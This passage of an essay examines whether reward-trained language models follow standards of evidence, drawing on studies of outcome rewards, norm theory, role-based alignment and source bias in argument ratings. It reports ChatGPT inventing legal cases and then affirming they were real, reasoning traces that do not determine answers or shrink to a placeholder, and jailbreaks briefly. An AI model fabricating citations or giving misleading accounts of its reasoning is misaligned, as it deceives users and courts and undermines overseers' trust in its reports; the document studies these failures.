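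Anthropic's distinction resembles Searle's between asserting and pretending to assert, but it covers nonfiction too. A persuasive essay, for example, uses real evidence, but its author may not believe the conclusion. The exemption doesn't extend to everything in an answer. In the *Titanic* monologue, the survivor's oath that the ship sank in one piece is performative, but a note after the monologue explaining what really happened would be a sincere assertion.

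Publishing a rule doesn't by itself train a model to follow it. A developer can put the rule in the prompt, write it into a grader's rubric, or train the model on documents that explain it. In the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, such documents partly changed what the model learned from later examples, which offers some support for the last option. A rule that exempts role-play set up by the user helps only if the model can tell that the user set it up.

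## Does scoring well by a standard amount to following it?

In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a gap in it. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976 with the help of a computer. Because the theorem is true, a verifier that checked only the conclusion would have given Kempe's flawed proof full marks. Similarly, a legal brief that correctly argues that a claim reached the court too late is still unacceptable if it cites a decision that no court ever made.

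Sarma's *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) recounts *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which lawyers filed a court brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. When the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, the reply was yes.

A standard includes what counts as adequate support for a conclusion, so Kempe's proof and the lawyer's brief both fail to meet the standards of their fields. A reward that depends only on the conclusion can't penalize inadequate support. Such a reward might still encourage good reasoning indirectly, if good reasoning is the easiest way to reach right answers.

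### What happens to the reasoning when only the answer counts

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often reward only the answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) used two measures to test how this affects the reasoning.

*Causal importance* is how much the model's answer depends on what it wrote. The researchers cut the reasoning off after k of its T tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability p_k of the answer it chose when it had the full reasoning. The score is

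(1/T) Σ_k JS(p_k, p_T)

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the model already gives its eventual answer a probability of 97% after the first few words, cutting the rest changes almost nothing and the score is near zero. The score is high when the answer becomes likely only towards the end.

*Sufficiency* is whether a reader could get the answer from the reasoning alone. The researchers delete the answer from the reasoning and give the rest to another language model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. The score is 1 if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise.

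Neither measure tests whether the steps are valid. Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out both 6s. The answer is right, the model relied on its reasoning, and a reader could repeat the trick without seeing the question. Both scores could therefore be high, even though the same method turns 12/24 into 1/4 instead of 1/2. This makes low scores more informative than high ones.

Yu and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 kinds of exercise, from geometry to small Sudokus. Causal importance fell on 19 of them and ended below 0.1 on 18, while sufficiency fell on 17. In the most extreme example, a Llama model of similar size was trained on futoshiki, a number puzzle, and its reasoning afterward consisted of the words "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its instructions.

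One explanation is that the model didn't need written reasoning for these exercises. To test this, the researchers retrained it to answer directly. Answering directly was about 5 points more accurate on average on the exercises where both measures had ended below 0.15, but reasoning first was 18 points more accurate on the others. Training on outcomes thus seems to leave the model's written reasoning empty mainly where writing it out doesn't help earn reward.

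Harder mathematics fits this explanation. The same training on the most difficult level of MATH, a set of competition problems, improved everything:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 11% | 56% |
| Causal importance | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| Sufficiency | 0.23 | 0.42 |

Even here, the reasoning often didn't determine the answer. If the last two figures for correctness and sufficiency describe the same set of answers, at least 14% of the answers were correct but came with reasoning that didn't determine them.

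#### Paying for the reasoning as well

The obvious remedy is to reward the reasoning too. Yu and colleagues added one of their measures to the ordinary reward:

r = correctness + α · sufficiency, or r = correctness + β · causal importance

The researchers estimated causal importance from ten cuts, instead of one at every token, to save computation. A weight of 1 worked best for each measure. Rewarding one measure generally raised the other too, and final accuracy stayed about the same. A model could inflate its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, so they tested a stricter version that deletes any restatement of the question, and that score also rose.

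The total reward is a weighted sum, so at a weight of 1, a wrong answer with sufficient reasoning earns 1 point, the same as a right answer with useless reasoning. A developer could avoid this by rewarding the reasoning only when the answer is right. But the model that crosses out the sixes would still get both points, because the added reward is for reasoning that leads to the answer, whether or not it justifies the answer.

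Training the model on examples of good reasoning can also raise both measures. On eight exercises where both had been close to zero, the researchers first trained the model on explanations by o3-mini, a stronger model they had asked to write as if teaching a student. After 64 explanations and the usual reinforcement learning, causal importance was about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency was about 0.65 instead of less than 0.1. With enough explanations, accuracy also ended higher, because the explanations, unlike the added reward, give the model new information about how to solve a problem.

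A grader can catch an invalid proof only by checking its steps. A program can do that if the proof is in a formal language. In a legal brief, a program can check that a cited case exists, but someone still has to read the case to see whether it supports the claim.

### Can an optimiser respond to a norm?

Better graders would not help if Sarma is right that a system built by optimisation can't follow norms. Sarma distinguishes norms from rules, which forbid specific things, such as a particular phrase. A norm, such as "do not assert anything without enough evidence", also covers situations that nobody foresaw.

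On this account, a norm governs a system only if the system can treat some boundaries as absolute, instead of weighing them against other goods, and can stop when it is about to cross one, even if continuing has the highest expected value. The signal to stop can't come from more reasoning, because a system whose reasoning has gone wrong can't rely on that reasoning to find the fault, and a monitor added to check the reasoning would itself need a monitor. Sarma compares the mechanism needed to a watchdog timer, a circuit that restarts a computer when its main program hangs, without diagnosing the cause.

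Sarma argues that training with rewards does the reverse. It converts all values into a single number and favours whatever scores highest. If accuracy is worth 100 points and a false answer would bring 101 points of user satisfaction, training favours the false answer. ChatGPT's invented cases were therefore not a malfunction, because its training had favoured confident, well-formatted answers like these.

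As with the strict priority discussed earlier, if satisfaction has an upper limit, a large enough weight on accuracy prevents this trade between finished answers. When outcomes are uncertain, no finite weight prevents it.

#### Constraints

A developer can also remove forbidden answers before applying the reward. Suppose a program discards every draft that cites a case missing from the court's database, and the developer uses the reward only to choose among the rest. A draft that cites an invented case then can't be chosen, however satisfying it is otherwise.

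Sarma replies that such a filter manages the system from outside, and that needing one confirms that the optimiser has no boundaries of its own. This changes the question, because the judge and the opposing lawyer need to know whether the boundary holds, and it holds equally well if a separate program enforces it. Sarma's stronger reply is that a finite list of checks can't capture a norm. For example, the database check would pass a real case that decided the opposite of what the brief claims.

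Sarma argues that strict priority between standards also fails, because the system must at some point stop improving on the first standard and turn to the second, and that point shows how much improvement on the first it will give up for the second. The objection is fair when the first standard comes in degrees. But a cited case either exists or doesn't, so once every citation is real, the system has no further improvement to give up.

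#### Learned refusals

The argument seems most convincing for refusals that a model learns in training. Sarma regards these as heavily weighted preferences, and explains jailbreaks as prompts that change the situation until complying scores higher than refusing. The Wikipedia search experiment described earlier gives some support to this view, because how often that model declined to answer depended on how many points it got for declining.

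The formula for the optimal policy also assigns some probability to every answer the reference model might give. If the reference model invents a case half the time, β is 0.04 and inventing one lowers the reward by 1 point, the optimal policy still invents a case about once in 72 billion answers. Sarma would call this only a strong preference. Yet anyone who broke a norm that rarely would count as following it by every ordinary test. The practical problem is that real training doesn't reach the optimum.

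A trained model doesn't maximise its reward while it is answering. The reward shaped the parameters during training, and the trained network computes probabilities for the next token without using the reward. Sarma makes the same distinction about people. Evolution selected brains for reproductive success, but those brains don't calculate reproductive success, and they can override their impulses. Training could likewise have produced a mechanism that stops unsupported claims. Whether it did depends on the network and can't be determined from the form of the training objective.

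A successful jailbreak doesn't by itself prove that a model lacks the capacity to follow a norm, since Sarma accepts that people who ignore a norm under pressure keep that capacity. Sarma's argument is a good reason not to infer a firm boundary from a high score, but it doesn't show that optimisation could never produce such a boundary.

### Norms as predictions of what people accept

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, see people and language models as much more alike. They propose that people also act by completing patterns. Someone deciding what to do implicitly asks "What kind of person am I?" and "What does a person like me do in this situation?", then acts on the most fitting continuation. A norm exists where people conventionally approve of a behaviour, or disapprove of its opposite, even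 among strangers. Many norms, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation, have no agreed wording, so following a norm can't require stating it.

If this is right, a model that accurately predicts what is appropriate in a courtroom or a nursery follows norms in much the way people do, and it doesn't need a separate mechanism to check its predictions.

Leibo and colleagues apply the theory to evidence too. In their view, a reason justifies a claim for a community if the community's norms allow the step from one to the other. Psychologists accept the methods of psychology, and logicians accept those of logic. This goes further than Toulmin, who held that the pattern of argument is the same in every field. Leibo and colleagues hold that even the rules of logic are norms that change over time, and that no one can judge from outside all communities which norms are best.

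They also draw on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's view that people often decide first and find their reasons afterwards. Those reasons may not have caused the decision, but other people hear them, repeat them and act on them later. On this view, a model whose reasoning has little effect on its answer resembles a person explaining a snap judgement. That might excuse a good explanation that came after the decision, but no community would accept the words "reasoning process here" as a good explanation.

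Because of this theory, they oppose a single standard for all uses. They argue that a model that tries to suit every audience ends up talking like a corporate customer-service representative. They would prefer many systems that different communities can adapt, so that a comedy-writing tool may swear even if an assistant for kindergarten teachers may not.

#### When the community is wrong

Mathematicians accepted Kempe's flawed proof for eleven years. Heawood then showed that it failed by the rules they already had, and they agreed. Their standard was sound, but they had misapplied it and later corrected the mistake, so the case need not be a counterexample to the theory.

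The Salem witch trials are a harder case. In 1692 the court accepted *spectral evidence*, testimony that the accused's spirit had appeared to the witness and attacked them, and nineteen people were hanged. A model that perfectly predicted what the court would accept would have cited such visions, and its argument would have been appropriate by the court's standard.

Leibo and colleagues don't claim that whatever is appropriate is good. They point out that past societies considered slavery appropriate, and that appropriateness can stop people from discovering how unpopular an authoritarian regime is. They also accept that a community can judge its norms by its own goals. Forecasters, for example, learned that putting numbers on their beliefs and revising them made their predictions more accurate. The Salem court presumably wanted to convict only the guilty, so one could object that visions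 were a poor way to find them.

But that objection needs evidence that the convicted were innocent, and the court was using the wrong test of evidence. Unlike forecasters, who can wait and see whether an event happens, the judges could not have learned from any later event who was a witch. The minister Increase Mather did criticise spectral evidence that October, and the court that took over in 1693 largely disregarded such evidence. Leibo and colleagues' theory can explain how Mather's view spread, but it gives no reason to say that he was right before most people agreed with him.

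Prediction plausibly explains how a model applies a standard, but not which standard a developer should have it apply. That may not matter in ordinary cases, because most communities of lawyers, mathematicians and novelists have standards worth following. It matters when a developer defines success as agreement with the judges, because training then can't reward a model for identifying the judges' mistakes.

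### Standards that people negotiate for a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) mainly address the choice of standard. They reject the common aim of satisfying people's combined preferences. They argue that an AI system should be held to the standards that suit its social role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. For example, self-driving cars should follow the rules of the road even if most passengers would like to go faster.

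They do not object to scalar rewards in narrow tasks. People who want help with math homework can usually say how much extra length they would accept for a more reliable answer, so one number can represent the trade-off. They also think developers already train models on role-based standards without describing it that way. A judge who compares two answers is usually answering a question such as which one follows the instructions better. The judge's choice is evidence about a standard and may differ from what the judge personally wants.

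A text can score well by a standard without following it when many of the judges can't apply the standard well. Suppose ninety lay readers and ten lawyers compare two briefs. One cites an invented case that fits the argument perfectly, and the other cites a real case that fits less well. The lay readers choose the first, and the lawyers, who looked up the cases, choose the second. A reward model trained on all hundred choices would give the first brief a higher score, even though the ninety choices for it are mistakes under the standard for briefs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a similar point about harmful language, where a majority may not notice an insult to a minority, and they suggest giving more weight to the people most affected.

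#### Who decides when one assistant has many roles?

A general-purpose assistant may be used for both legal drafting and writing novels. One option is to vary the reward by context, using a mode the user selects or an instruction in the prompt. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this for limited systems but describe it as solving several narrow problems and combining the answers. This approach can't handle a person whose preferences develop over months or differ from one context to the next.

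For broader assistants, they propose the ideal of a good assistant. It doesn't assume it knows what the user wants, and it respects the interests of other people. When two options are hard to compare, it informs the user instead of pretending that one is better. If a user said "Tell me about the moon", it would probably ask what the answer is for.

This ideal doesn't define what counts as support for a legal claim, so the assistant has to take that from the legal profession. It also doesn't settle who decides which role applies. If the user decides, someone could request a courtroom speech with invented precedents for a novel, then paste it into a real brief. The novelist's standard would suit the request, even though the court reading the brief never agreed to it.

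Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give a partial answer when they discuss what to do without agreement. If a system hardly affects anyone but its users, letting them follow their own standards does little harm. Agreement matters when other people bear the consequences. By that reasoning, a novelist and a reader can settle the standard for a story between themselves, but courts and opposing parties should have a say in the standard for anything a lawyer files. But the assistant may not be able to tell where a text will end up, which makes the role another hidden context.

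They also suggest relying on the norms that people would agree to if they negotiated. That makes the proposal practical, since nobody can convene judges, novelists and readers for every new use. But somebody has to estimate what people would agree to, and at present that is mostly the developer, who writes the specification. Leibo and colleagues' many specialised systems would reduce the difficulty, because choosing a system would also mean choosing a standard, but they would require giving up the single assistant.

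### Stating the rules of evidence openly

Standards are easier for other people to challenge when they are written down, whoever sets them. In *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, Loi (2026) proposes that developers publish norms for how a model handles evidence, sources and uncertainty, as they already do for its ethics.

Loi's main example is what happens when a model rates the strength of an argument and knows who supposedly made it. In a preregistered study, five chat systems and one automatic evaluator rated fixed texts under different names, for a total of 2,976 usable ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the averages for GPT-6 Sol on two arguments about American AI policy:

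| Argument | Attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group | Attributed to College Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| For national security | 0.359 | 0.639 |
| For civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 |

The source's name made a large difference to one argument's rating and hardly any to the other's. A general dislike of CODEPINK can't explain this, because it would have lowered both of the group's ratings. Nor can a difference in quality between the texts, which would have affected both sources equally. The model may have marked the security argument down because an anti-war group was unlikely to make it. Loi considers this explanation supported but not proven, since the sources also differed in other ways. Two of the systems, GPT-4o and the automatic evaluator, showed only small effects.

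In an earlier, exploratory set of conversations, Claude Sonnet 4 defended its ratings with conflicting principles and never said when each applies. It wrote after one conversation that an argument's strength depends on its reasoning and evidence, whoever makes it, and after another that it is important to consider the source.

Each principle is reasonable for some claims, and Loi separates them by asking whether the reader can check the claim directly. A proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it, so the name should make no difference. When nobody can check testimony, it matters who is speaking and what they stand to lose. An environmental group that admits a benefit of nuclear power may deserve extra trust for speaking against its apparent interest, if it really made the statement. Whether the attribution is genuine is a separate question from whether the argument is good, but the models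 tended to answer both with one number.

Both principles apply to a legal precedent. Its authority comes from the court that decided it, so the source is essential. But anyone can look up whether the decision exists, and a lawyer's reputation should not replace that check.

#### Which norms belong in the document?

Loi contrasts two ways of writing such a constitution. A *Platonic* one prescribes the correct method of reasoning and ignores sources by default. A *Liberal* one protects the conditions under which people can reason together, and adopts only policies that nobody committed to open, self-correcting inquiry could reasonably reject. Loi prefers the Liberal version because most of the text models process is testimony, but grants that the Platonic one is right for proofs.

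The Liberal test gives a reason to reject spectral evidence even while the community accepts it, which Leibo and colleagues' theory does not. People on trial at Salem could reasonably object to a rule that let a court convict them on a witness's private vision, which no evidence could refute. The test isn't neutral, since it assumes a commitment to self-correcting inquiry that the judges may not have shared. People can also dispute which objections are reasonable. But if a developer publishes a norm and the reasons for it, critics at least have something definite to object to.

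Loi deliberately leaves open how a developer would get a model to follow the document. If the norms become items in a rubric, the model can learn to write answers that look careful about sources, and its written explanations may not describe how it reached its ratings. But an explicit norm lets a developer test directly whether the model follows it. If the norm is that the author's name must not affect the rating of a proof, the developer can change only the name and check whether the rating changes. For a legal brief, the developer could replace the supporting case in the model's materials with one decided the other way, and check whether the model withdraws the claim or keeps it and finds another citation.
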